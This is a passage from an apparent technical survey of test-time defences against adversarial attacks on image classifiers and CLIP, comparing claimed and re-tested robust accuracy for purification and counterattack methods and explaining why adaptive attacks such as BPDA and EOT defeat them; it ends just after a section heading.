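The other three defences avoid class labels altogether. Mao and colleagues observed that attacks on a classifier also disturb a task that nobody attacked, which is recognising two altered copies of the same photograph. They train a small two-layer network for this task on clean images, using the classifier's internal features as input. At test time, they make several copies of the incoming image by random cropping and recolouring, and do the same with other photographs. For two copies i and j of the incoming image, the contrastive loss is

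−log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ], summed over the other copies k.

Here the z's are the small network's features, cos is their similarity, and τ is 0.2. If a copy has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.2 with each of two copies of other photographs, the loss is 0.09. If an attack changes these similarities to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss rises to 0.79. The defence takes 40 steps to lower the loss, keeping its changes to the image within twice the attacker's budget, and then classifies the result.

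Mao and colleagues describe the other photographs as random images from a collection, but Croce and colleagues found that the released code uses the other attacked images in the same batch. A service built this way could label a photograph differently depending on what other users submitted at the same time.

Hwang and colleagues train a small network, the detector, to tell clean images from attacked ones using features from two layers of the base classifier. The training set includes blends of clean and attacked images so that the detector also learns to recognise weak attacks. The defender then uses the detector's gradient to change the input image so that the detector rates it as cleaner.

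Shi and colleagues compare the class scores for an image with those for a flipped and cropped copy, and change the image in steps that reduce the squared difference. They train the classifier on the same objective beforehand, so their method can't simply be added to an existing network. They don't use adversarial training.

An image can have a low value on any of these objectives, and so pass a test of naturalness or consistency, but still be misclassified. If the network labels a dog as a cat both before and after flipping, Shi and colleagues' method has no inconsistency to correct.

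Mao and colleagues support their defence with a theorem, but it only shows that an upper bound on accuracy rises, which doesn't mean that accuracy does. The theorem also assumes that the correct answer to the copy-matching task carries information about the class beyond what the attacked image contains. This is hard to believe, because that answer only records which copies came from the same photograph.

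### Results of the re-tests

Croce and colleagues included all four methods in their study of nine defences. These are the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255:

| Robust accuracy | Claimed | Re-tested | Base classifier alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge defence | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
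| Shi and colleagues | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518× |

The three defences with a robust base classifier all did worse than that classifier alone, but only AID-Purifier's loss is larger than sampling error. AID-Purifier also lowered the score on CIFAR-100 from 23.3% to 18.2%. It raised the score on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, from 10.5% to 29.1%, but the base classifier there was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues get over 40% from standard adversarial training.

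The accuracy claimed for Shi and colleagues' method was measured against a one-step attack. PGD with 20 steps left slightly higher accuracy (51.4%), which should have been a warning. Croce and colleagues ran 1,000 steps, using gradients averaged over the defence's intermediate images.

Two attacks on the hedge defence were compared on three networks. One is a transfer attack from the base classifier, and the other attacks the 5-step version of the defence.

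| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Base alone | Hedge, attack computed on the base | Hedge, worst of both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues' network | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues' network | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The apparent gains of 3 to 9 points disappear once the attacker takes the defence into account.

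A revising counter-sample can help the attacker, because it may lie further from the original photograph than the attacker could go alone. With a limit of 8/255 on each side, the image that the network finally classifies can be 16/255 from the original, or 24/255 with Mao and colleagues' larger limit. Adversarial training at 8/255 doesn't prepare a network for changes that large. An attacker who can influence the defender's steps gains the extra distance, which may be why AID-Purifier fell so far below its base.

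### Why the original adaptive attacks failed

Mao, Hwang and Shi and their colleagues all tested an attacker who knew about the defence, and all three groups used nearly the same attack. It maximises

L_class − λ · L_aux,

where L_aux is the quantity that the defence tries to reduce and λ sets its weight. The idea is to find an image that fools the classifier but already looks natural, so that the defence leaves it alone. Each group found that its defence survived this attack. Mao and colleagues concluded that the attacker does best with λ = 0, ignoring the defence, and used that setting for the rest of their experiments, including the ones on ImageNet.

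This attack has a goal the attacker doesn't need. The attacker only needs the network to mislabel the final counter-sample, whether or not the defence alters the image, and BPDA targets that mislabelling directly. Using BPDA and averaging 16 runs per step, Croce and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mao and colleagues' defence to 58.4%, compared with 63.9% under an attack computed on the base classifier.

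Wu and colleagues tried an attack much like BPDA on Carmon and colleagues' network. It lowered the defended accuracy from 66.4% to 65.8%, still above the 63.2% they measured for the base classifier. But their attack didn't average over the defence's random starting noise, and Croce and colleagues' stronger attack removed the defence's whole gain on the same network.

In their main tests, Wu and colleagues computed every attack on the base classifier. They argued that a defence should never interfere while the attack is under way. They had found that adding a defensive step to each attack step raised accuracy above 80%. That accuracy mostly reflects a weak attack, since the attacker would have done better by ignoring the defence.

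### The ImageNet figures

The re-tests used only small images, so they don't establish how these defences perform on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues report ImageNet results, as do Mao and colleagues, both using networks trained with fast adversarial training, which takes less computation than standard adversarial training. Shi and colleagues tested only on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

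| Accuracy on ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Attack | Base alone | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge defence, ResNet-50 | PGD, 100 steps | 30.1% | 34.4–34.7% |
| Hedge defence, ResNet-101 | PGD, 100 steps | 33.2% | 38.5% |
| Mao and colleagues, ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps | 28.5% | 31.3% |
| Mao and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps | 27.8% | 30.9% |

None of these attacks took the defence into account. On CIFAR-10, attacks computed on the base classifier had shown gains of 3 to 9 points for the same two defences, but those gains vanished. The ImageNet gains are no larger, at about 3 to 5 points, and there is no strong reason to expect them to survive an attack that takes the defence into account. Both groups used a publicly released ResNet-50, apparently the same one, yet its accuracy without the defence was 1.6 points higher under the longer attack. This difference presumably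 comes from how they prepared the images or ran the attacks, and it is about half the size of Mao and colleagues' gain.

Hwang and colleagues tested AID-Purifier on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images 64 pixels across. They attacked three adversarially trained networks at ε = 8/255 and reported accuracy under the most effective of four attacks in each case. AID-Purifier raised accuracy from 20.8% to 21.2%, from 21.0% to 24.3% and from 26.9% to 31.0%.

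The second of these gains is mostly illusory. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that works, was the most effective one against the base classifier, but its examples are easily moved out of the wrong class. Under PGD, accuracy on that network rose only from 24.1% to 24.3%. The third network also gained about four points under PGD, but those attacks were again computed on the base classifier. Hwang and colleagues also ran their combined-loss attack and found that purification still helped, but this kind of attack had failed to expose the weakness on CIFAR-10.

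### Averaging shifted copies

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent defence that doesn't use a search. The defence shifts the incoming image by up to d pixels in each direction, which gives (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 when d is 3. It runs each copy through the first part of the network, shifts the resulting feature maps back into line, and averages them. The rest of the network classifies the average. The copies are counter-samples in a loose sense, since the defender computes them from the image but doesn't optimise them.

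Averaging over shifts is meant to work because an attacker tunes a perturbation to exact pixel positions. Each shift should change how the perturbation disturbs the features, so the disturbances should partly cancel. If they were uncorrelated, averaging 49 of them would shrink the typical error to 1/√49, or 14%, of its size. Lao and colleagues measured the disturbances in a vision transformer on ImageNet and found average correlations of 0.09 to 0.41, depending on the layer, with 0.36 at the last layer. For errors of equal size, a correlation of 0.36 would leave about 61% of the original error rather than 14%.

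The CIFAR-10 experiments included an attacker who knew every shift and could compute gradients through all the copies. The base classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and ε was 8/255.

| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Base alone | Averaging, attacker unaware | Averaging, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.4% | 55.2% | 52.4% |
| Worst of four attacks on each image | 45.9% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
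| AutoAttack | 44.1% | 49.8% | Not reported |

This is better evidence than any of the four earlier defences had. Averaging shifted copies involves no long optimisation loop and need not be random, so there is less to spoil the gradient, and a gain of five points remained when the attacker knew about the defence. But AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.8%, lower than those attacks did, even without taking the defence into account. A version that did take it into account would probably reduce accuracy further.

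On ImageNet, Lao and colleagues report large gains on networks without adversarial training. With d = 3 and ε = 4/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 9.5% to 22.0% on a ResNet-50. On a small vision transformer it rose to 42.5%, from about 4% judging by their recovery figures, and clean accuracy rose from 74.9% to 75.2%. They don't say that the attack behind these accuracy figures was adapted to the defence, and it looks weak. The undefended ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 15.2% at ε = 1/255 to 8.5% at 8/255, where a strong attack should leave almost none. In Bokobza and Mirsky's tests, a gradient-free query attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 every time at 12.75/255.

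Lao and colleagues argue that an aware attack is impractical at this size because the memory needed for one ImageNet picture rises from 346 MB to 10.6 GB. Many graphics cards have that much memory, and an attacker could also reduce the requirement by computing the average first and then processing the copies one at a time. Lao and colleagues ran an aware attack themselves, with 100 steps of PGD through all the shifts, to measure the correlations in the vision transformer, but they did not report accuracy under this attack.

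## Test-time counterattacks for CLIP

Most of the revising defences above started from an adversarially trained network. Since 2025, researchers have tried a similar idea on ordinary CLIP without retraining it. Xing and colleagues proposed the first such method, the test-time counterattack (TTC), which pushes an image away from its original position in CLIP's internal representation. On ImageNet, TTC raises accuracy under a weak attack from 1% to 38%, and later versions reportedly exceed 50%. But these figures come from attacks that ignore the defence, and accuracy has fallen steeply whenever someone has tried an attack that takes it into account.

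### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two networks trained together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The image encoder f turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a terrier". CLIP then picks the caption whose embedding is closest in direction to the picture's, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

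Small differences in similarity decide the label. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the right caption and 0.28 to a wrong one. CLIP divides similarities by a temperature, typically 0.01, before converting them into probabilities, so the right caption gets 88% of the probability that the two share. If the two captions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, turning the picture's embedding by 1.8° is enough to make them tie. An attacker with the weights can follow the gradient to find pixel changes that do this, and nothing in CLIP's ordinary training prevents it. At ε = 4/255, ten steps of PGD reduce CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to zero.

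### The counterattack step by step

TTC handles an incoming image x as follows:

1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 to every pixel value, and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length: τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
2. If τ is 0.2 or more, stop and classify the noisy image.
3. Otherwise, start from the same noise and take two gradient steps that increase ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, keeping the total change δ within 4/255.
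4. Average the starting noise and the results of the two steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify x plus this average.

If an embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, τ is 0.15 and the counterattack goes ahead. If the noise moves it by 2.5, τ is 0.25 and TTC stops. The weights in step 4 are 1.6% for the starting noise, 11.7% for the first step and 86.7% for the second. The search also needs the noise to get started, because an unchanged image is at distance zero from itself and gives no useful gradient.

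This objective does not use the classes. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, object that it rewards any large movement of the embedding, whether or not the movement leads back to the right label. The counterattack may work because the original attack moved the image along directions to which the encoder is very sensitive. Maximizing movement could find the same directions and move the image partway back along them.

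### False stability

The threshold in step 2 is meant to keep the defence from changing clean images. Xing and colleagues compared clean and attacked images on 16 datasets, using 100 images from each, and found that small amounts of noise moved the embeddings of attacked images unusually little, while stronger noise moved them a lot. They call this "false stability" and take it as a sign that an attacker has trapped the image in a bad region.

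Their theoretical explanation is weak. They argue that PGD leads to a point where the encoder responds strongly in the attack's direction, and that random noise has almost no component in that direction. But random noise has components in every direction, and all of them move the embedding. For small noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel value, the average squared movement is σ² times the sum of the squares of all the encoder's slopes. One steep slope adds to this sum, so the attacked image can be more stable only if the other slopes have become flatter, which their argument does not explain.

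Wu and colleagues based the hedge defence on the opposite observation, that small noise disturbs attacked images more than clean ones. Both findings could be right, because the two groups studied different networks and measured different things. Wu and colleagues looked at predictions from adversarially trained networks, where an attack often pushes an image only just past the decision boundary, so a little noise can undo it. An attack on ordinary CLIP can go much further. Adversarial training also makes the encoder less sensitive to pixel changes, by orders of magnitude in Xing and colleagues' measurements. When they added TTC to adversarially trained versions of CLIP, they had to use the original encoder to compute τ.

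False stability is not a reliable sign of an attack, even on ordinary CLIP. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, measured the same shift on 20 datasets and found that, as attacks got stronger, it rose, fell or levelled off depending on the dataset. On a set of sketches of ImageNet classes, it rose as ε went from 1/255 to 4/255, then fell at 8/255.

### What TTC achieves on ImageNet

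Xing and colleagues compared TTC with the anti-adversary layer and the hedge defence, both adapted to CLIP, and with averaging predictions over nine flipped and cropped copies of each image. They also fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial examples using three published methods, TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE. The attack was ten-step PGD.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Clean, settings for 1/255 | Attacked, ε = 1/255 | Clean, settings for 4/255 | Attacked, ε = 4/255 |
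|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 59.7% | 1.2% | 59.7% | 0.0% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 54.3% | 8.7% | 54.3% | 0.2% |
| Hedge defence | 54.5% | 6.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Flips and crops | 60.0% | 31.0% | 60.0% | 6.3% |
| TTC | 49.4% | 38.4% | 34.0% | 12.7% |
| TeCoA | 34.9% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 3.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 36.1% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 3.3% |
| FARE | 48.8% | 14.0% | 40.5% | 0.7% |

TTC scores much higher than fine-tuning here, but the two faced different attackers. For the fine-tuned models, the attacker computed gradients on the network that classified the images. For TTC and the other test-time defences, the attacker had CLIP's weights but didn't know about the defence. PMG-AFT's 21.4% was therefore measured under a white-box attack, and TTC's 38.4% under an attack transferred from the base classifier.

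The fine-tuned models are also weak examples of their kind, because Xing and colleagues trained them on the much smaller TinyImageNet, using attacks of only two steps. Under attack, TeCoA kept 48.6% accuracy on TinyImageNet but only 18.9% on ImageNet. Adding TTC to the fine-tuned models raised their ImageNet accuracy under attack at ε = 1/255 by 4.3 points for TeCoA, 2.9 for PMG-AFT and 16.6 for FARE, again with an attacker who ignored TTC.

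TTC with two steps lowers clean accuracy by 10.3 points on ImageNet, compared with an average of 1.8 points over all 16 datasets. Random noise alone lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points, so nearly all of the ImageNet loss must come from clean images that fell below the threshold and were counterattacked unnecessarily. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increases ImageNet accuracy under attack by only 2.5 points, so at 0.2 TTC already counterattacks most of the attacked images it can rescue, along with many clean ones.

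The defender must also choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the attack is. Xing and colleagues used two steps against attacks with ε = 1/255 and five against 4/255, but the five-step version classifies only 34.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly. They recommend no more than three steps when the attack is unknown. Kim and Um tested TTC at its default settings against a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, and its accuracy on ImageNet was 4.7%. Its clean accuracy was 51.8%, which suggests they used the two-step version.

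### What the later methods change

Four later methods try to choose a better direction for the counterattack, a better test of whether the image needs one, or both.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, argue that TTC follows its gradient into too narrow a range of solutions. Their method, DOC, adds a random direction at right angles to the gradient at each step and carries over part of the previous step's direction. If g is the gradient scaled to length 1 and r is a random direction, also of length 1 and perpendicular to g, the step follows the signs of

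m ← μm + (1 − μ)(g + λr).

The random part helps even though it is small. Accuracy under attack was highest at λ = 0.05, averaging 31.5% compared with 27.3% at λ = 0. If the values in g and r are both normally distributed, a random part of that size changes only about 1.6% of the signs in the first step.

DOC also averages the shift over several noisy copies and replaces TTC's threshold with a gradual threshold. The paper's explanation of this threshold contradicts its formula. According to the text, a small shift suggests a clean image, but the formula gives images with small shifts the strongest counterattack, as TTC does.

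*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the shift at two noise levels, 4/255 and 32/255, and treats an image as attacked if the difference between the two shifts is large. This uses the second half of the false stability finding, that attacked images become very sensitive once the noise is strong enough. The method also adjusts the strength of the counterattack to each image and averages the final predictions over flipped and cropped copies.

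MAC, the method from Kim and Um, replaces noise with geometric changes. It takes the original image and a copy that it has slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled, sometimes with blur or colour changes as well. It counterattacks both for four steps within 8/255. It then alters each one again at random and measures how far the embedding moves, d, relative to its length. Unlike TTC's noise shift, d rose steadily with the strength of the attack on all 20 datasets. MAC multiplies each counterattack by

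w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − 0.7)/0.01)),

and averages the class similarities of the two results. The weight is nearly an on–off switch: at d = 0.68 it is 0.12, and at d = 0.72 it is 0.88.

ATAC, from Su and Balogh, drops the pixel search and corrects the embedding directly. It flips the image once and rotates it by 15° and 30° each way, which gives five copies, and compares their embeddings with the original's. If all five differ from the original in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and moves its embedding seven times the average difference towards the copies. (The printed formula points the other way, presumably because of a slip in the sign.)

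The figures below are for ImageNet, and none of the attacks took the defence into account. ATAC is missing because its main tests covered 13 other datasets.

| Defence | ε | Attack | Clean | Attacked | TTC in the same test, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOC | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 46.5% | 43.7% | 39.2% |
| DOC | 4/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 41.9% | 24.6% | 13.1% |
| FPT-Noise | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 57.2% | 53.2% | 38.4% |
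| FPT-Noise | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 57.4% | 56.0% | 6.3% |
| MAC | 4/255 | PGD, 100 steps | 61.7% | 47.6% | 4.7% |

MAC has the best results, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It is also fairly fast, taking 0.14 seconds per image compared with 0.06 for CLIP alone and 0.08 for TTC. DOC still loses 13 to 18 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

FPT-Noise did slightly better under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack. This is probably because AutoAttack stops as soon as it fools the undefended model, which makes it a poor transfer attack, as Croce and colleagues found. MAC's average over ten other datasets was also higher under AutoAttack (47.4%) than under PGD (45.2%).

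Some of the comparisons in the FPT-Noise paper are unreliable. Under AutoAttack, its figures for the hedge defence are the same as those for undefended CLIP on all 16 datasets, for both clean and attacked images, so the defence was probably not running. Under PGD, its ImageNet figures for the hedge defence and the anti-adversary layer are about twice those that Xing and colleagues reported for nominally the same settings.

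A newer method, *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), uses separate tests to decide whether to intervene and how strongly. It intervenes when slight shifts of the image change the class probabilities, and sets the strength by comparing the effects of weak and strong noise. The paper reports substantial gains on ImageNet and finds that existing defences get much worse as attacks become stronger.

### Why some defences score higher under attack

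True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always submit the image unchanged. Yet ATAC averaged 80.9% under attack and 60.2% on clean images. On Country211, where the task is to guess the country where a photograph was taken, it scored 65.6% under attack and 16.5% on clean images.

Su and Balogh trace this to the attack. Ordinary PGD uses the correct label to move the image's embedding directly away from the correct caption. Rotating or flipping the image undoes part of this movement, which reveals its direction. ATAC then moves the embedding a long way in the reverse direction and arrives at the correct caption. Because the attack reveals the correct label in this way, ATAC can correctly classify even images that CLIP misclassified before the attack.

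They tested this explanation by changing how much the attack depends on the correct label. These are averages over six datasets:

| Attack on undefended CLIP | CLIP alone | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| PGD, ε = 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD, stopping once the label changes | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| PGD, moving the embedding without using labels | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| PGD, aiming for a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

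A larger budget made the attack less effective, which is a standard sign of a faulty evaluation. Aiming for a particular wrong class more than halved ATAC's score and still almost always fooled CLIP alone. An attacker can therefore use this targeted attack, which leaks less, with almost no loss of effectiveness against CLIP and without knowing anything about ATAC.

The same leak probably raises the scores of the other counterattacks, some of which do better on attacked images than on clean ones. PCAM is a two-class set of tissue images on which CLIP does little better than guessing. In tests by Jiang and colleagues at ε = 1/255, TTC correctly classified 53.1% of clean PCAM images and 65.1% of attacked ones, while DOC correctly classified 53.5% and 62.4%. On aircraft photographs, MAC with a larger version of CLIP scored 28.0% on clean images and 31.3% on attacked ones. On ImageNet, none of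 these defences scores higher under attack, but the leak could still account for part of their gains. Repeating the ImageNet tests with attacks aimed at chosen wrong classes would show how much.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Xing and colleagues describe an attack on their own method but give no results for it. In this attack, the attacker replaces the counterattack with a single step and computes gradients through it. Su and Balogh later ran two attacks designed for TTC and two for ATAC, and Kim and Um ran one designed for MAC. All five attacks used ε = 4/255, and none of the reported results are for ImageNet.

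| Average robust accuracy | Datasets | PGD on undefended CLIP | Best attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC (Su and Balogh) | 6 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ATAC (Su and Balogh) | 6 | 76.7% | 7.2% |
| MAC (Kim and Um) | 10 | 45.2% | 17.5% |

The adaptive results for TTC and ATAC are all multiples of 1/240, so they probably come from about 240 images per dataset. This sample is small, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance. The attacks on TTC took less than 0.2 seconds per image.

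Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues report an attack of this kind. Jiang and colleagues say their results support the importance of diverse counterattacks in resisting "adaptive and strong" attacks, but those attacks were ordinary ones with a larger budget. DOC keeps TTC's objective and changes only how it searches, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better against an attacker who knows about the defence.

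#### Aiming for the stopping threshold

An attacker can also exploit TTC's threshold. If noise moves an image's embedding by at least 0.2, TTC skips the counterattack and classifies the image with only random noise added. Random noise barely protects CLIP on ImageNet at ε = 1/255 and doesn't protect it at all at 4/255. So the attacker needs an image that CLIP misclassifies even with noise, and whose embedding is as sensitive to noise as that of an ordinary photograph.

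Su and Balogh designed an attack on TTC that does roughly this, by raising both the classification loss and the distance that the counterattack moves the embedding. It reduced TTC's average accuracy to 2.8%. They also ran an attack that they credit to Xing and colleagues, which keeps that distance small so that the counterattack goes ahead but has little effect. This reduced accuracy slightly further, to 1.3%. A better threshold would therefore not be enough to protect TTC. Avoiding the threshold may be harder on ImageNet, where many clean images already fall below it, but an attacker can use the second attack there.

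Some attacks may get past the threshold even if they weren't designed to. Deng and colleagues replaced the threshold in FPT-Noise with TTC's and measured average accuracy over 16 datasets at ε = 1/255. With TTC's threshold, accuracy was 46.7% under PGD but 10.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.1% and 56.9% with their own. The simplest explanation is that AutoAttack, which stops early, produces images that don't show false stability. But at ε = 4/255, Jiang and colleagues found that TTC's average accuracy was almost the same under PGD (21.4%) and AutoAttack (22.0%). The effect may be limited to small values of ε, or the two groups may have set up AutoAttack differently.

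#### How far to trust MAC's 17.5%

MAC is the only one of these methods that keeps a sizeable gain under an attack designed to defeat it. Its 17.5% compares well with adversarial fine-tuning. In Xing and colleagues' tests at ε = 4/255, the fine-tuning method PMG-AFT averages about 6% on nine of the same ten datasets, although a version trained on more suitable images would presumably do better.

Kim and Um attacked MAC with 100 steps of PGD and BPDA, using the identity function as the substitute. This is a poor choice because MAC moves the picture. It can shift its second copy by up to 4% of the image's width, about nine pixels out of 224, and rotate it by up to 5°. A gradient computed on the moved copy lands on the wrong pixels of the original. Shifting and rotating have usable derivatives, so Kim and Um could have differentiated through them to put the gradient on the right pixels.

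These geometric changes also provide nearly all of MAC's robustness. Without them, its accuracy under ordinary PGD falls from 45.2% to 6.0%. An attacker should therefore use EOT with many random shifts and rotations at each step. Kim and Um describe their attack as a form of EOT, but they mention only one random set of views per step.

Kim and Um also tested MAC against DI²-FGSM, an older attack that randomly resizes the image as it runs, so that the result depends less on exact pixel positions. They computed the attack on undefended CLIP, with no knowledge of MAC, and it reduced MAC's average accuracy to 21.3%. The attack designed for MAC reduced it to 17.5%, about four points lower. This small difference suggests that a better attack, combining full knowledge of MAC with correctly aligned gradients averaged over many random changes, would probably reduce accuracy well below 17.5%.

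If the attack designed for MAC caused the same proportional drop on ImageNet as on the ten smaller datasets, MAC's 47.6% would fall to about 18%. This estimate is rough because the drop varies between datasets.

#### Who has re-tested these defences

All the re-tests of TTC come from people proposing a replacement for it, who have a reason to want it to look weak, but their results agree. Besides the 1.3% from Su and Balogh, Kim and Um found that TTC kept only 2.4% accuracy on images designed to defeat MAC. No outside group appears to have published an adaptive attack on DOC, FPT-Noise, ATAC or MAC, or one that tests any CLIP counterattack on ImageNet. Such an attack would not take unusual resources. MAC needs only about a quarter of a gigabyte of graphics memory per image and a handful of passes through CLIP, so an attacker could run hundreds of steps with several random repeats at each.

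## Replacing the image with a cleaned or regenerated one

Purification can use simple image processing or a generative model. Simple image processing offers no protection on ImageNet once the attacker takes it into account. Diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, still make a classifier more robust, but by much less than early tests suggested, and purifying each image takes hundreds of network passes.

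### Smoothing and quilting

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tests five ways of cleaning ImageNet pictures. Three are simple: cropping and rescaling, reducing each colour to 3 bits (eight levels), and JPEG compression. The other two rebuild the whole picture.

Total variance minimisation randomly discards half of the pixel values and looks for the smoothest image that roughly agrees with the rest. It chooses the image z that minimises

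‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖ + 0.03 · TV(z),

where M is 1 for the values it kept and 0 for the others, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. If an attacker changes a flat row of 120, 120, 120 to 128, 112, 128, the row's total variation rises from 0 to 32, so the method tends to flatten it again. It also flattens real detail such as fur.

Image quilting replaces each 5 × 5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches from clean ImageNet photographs. It picks either the closest match or one of the ten closest at random, and joins overlapping patches along the least visible seam. None of the attacker's pixels remain, but the attacker still influences which patches the defence picks.

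Guo and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on images transformed in each way. They then attacked it with four methods, assuming the attacker had the new weights but ignored the transformation. The attacker's changes averaged 6% of the image's overall magnitude.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Clean | Under the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | 65.4% | 41.1–49.5% |
| Total variance minimisation | 66.3% | 31.4–48.4% |
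| Quilting | 69.7% | 30.5–39.6% |

Two different 60% figures are reported for this work. According to the abstract, the best defence "eliminates 60% of strong gray-box" attacks, which is the share of attacks stopped. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al.) instead cites an accuracy of over 60% for the strongest defences, at a much smaller perturbation budget of 1% of the image's size.

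Guo and colleagues expected their two rebuilding methods to resist attackers who knew about them, because both are random and hard to differentiate. EOT deals with the randomness, and BPDA with the difficulty of differentiating. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity function against JPEG and bit reduction, and both together against total variance minimisation and quilting. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they made an InceptionV3 network give whatever wrong label they chose every time, and accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence at the 1% budget. This budget is a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in their text but 0.005 in their table. The table is probably right, since 1% of a typical image's root-mean-square value is about 0.005, or 1.3 of the 255 levels.

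They also broke a defence by Xie and colleagues that enlarges each ImageNet picture by a random amount and pads it with zeros. Xie and colleagues had measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack and dismissed averaging over more random sizes as "computationally impossible". An attack using EOT, which does this averaging, reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 8/255.

Simple cleaning still fails in newer settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on images of shop web pages read by AI agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, it was 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

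### Early generative purifiers

A generative model has learned what natural images look like, so it should be better at separating the attacker's change from real detail, but an image can look natural and still fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues showed this for Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one its generator can produce. The generator could produce images that looked like the original digit but that the classifier got wrong, and even a perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged.

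Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) used a score network, which estimates how to change an image to make it more probable. Their defence adds noise and takes up to eight steps of the form

x ← x + α · s(x),

where s is the network's estimate. This is the purification defence whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.7% to 33.7% when Croce and colleagues differentiated through it instead of using BPDA. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, repeated the comparison independently and got 66.9% and 33.5%. The defence therefore gives some real protection to an ordinary network, but about half of what BPDA had suggested.

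BPDA's use of the identity function to approximate a purifier works poorly for generative purifiers because they change even clean images a lot. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how purifiers respond to small changes in clean images. JPEG and simple filters stayed close to the identity, but diffusion purifiers did not, so BPDA's gradients did not match their behaviour.

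### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise to an image. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure, introduced by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, starts partway through this process instead:

1. Add noise up to a chosen time t*, where 0 is the incoming image and 1 is almost pure noise: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. Here z is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
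2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0, removing the noise in small random steps.
3. Classify the result with the unchanged base classifier.

On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.15, which takes 150 denoising steps. With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.79. Noising the image then shrinks an attacker's change of 4 levels to 3.5 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 59 levels.

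The noise is about 17 times as large as the attacker's change at any single pixel. But the attacker's change is a coordinated pattern of 150,528 values, and the noise mostly cancels out across that many values. Someone who had the original photograph and knew the pattern could still detect it at about 23 standard deviations, so the noise doesn't erase the attack. The defence works only if the diffusion model removes the pattern along with the noise, and an adaptive attacker can look for patterns the model keeps.

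A larger t* removes more of the attack but also more of the picture. The diffusion model fills the gaps with plausible detail, which may belong to the wrong class, such as another breed of dog. In *ADBM* (2024), raising the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 improved a diffusion purifier's robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% at ε = 8/255, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. If t* is too large, robust accuracy falls too, because the purifier no longer reproduces the right object.

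Nie and colleagues support their method with two theorems, neither of which predicts its accuracy. Under the first, adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but closer distributions can still be easy to tell apart. The second limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one. This limit is the size of the attack plus terms that grow with t*, so it is smallest at t* = 0, when the defence does nothing. The second theorem therefore explains why too much noise is harmful, but not why some noise should help.

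### The original ImageNet results

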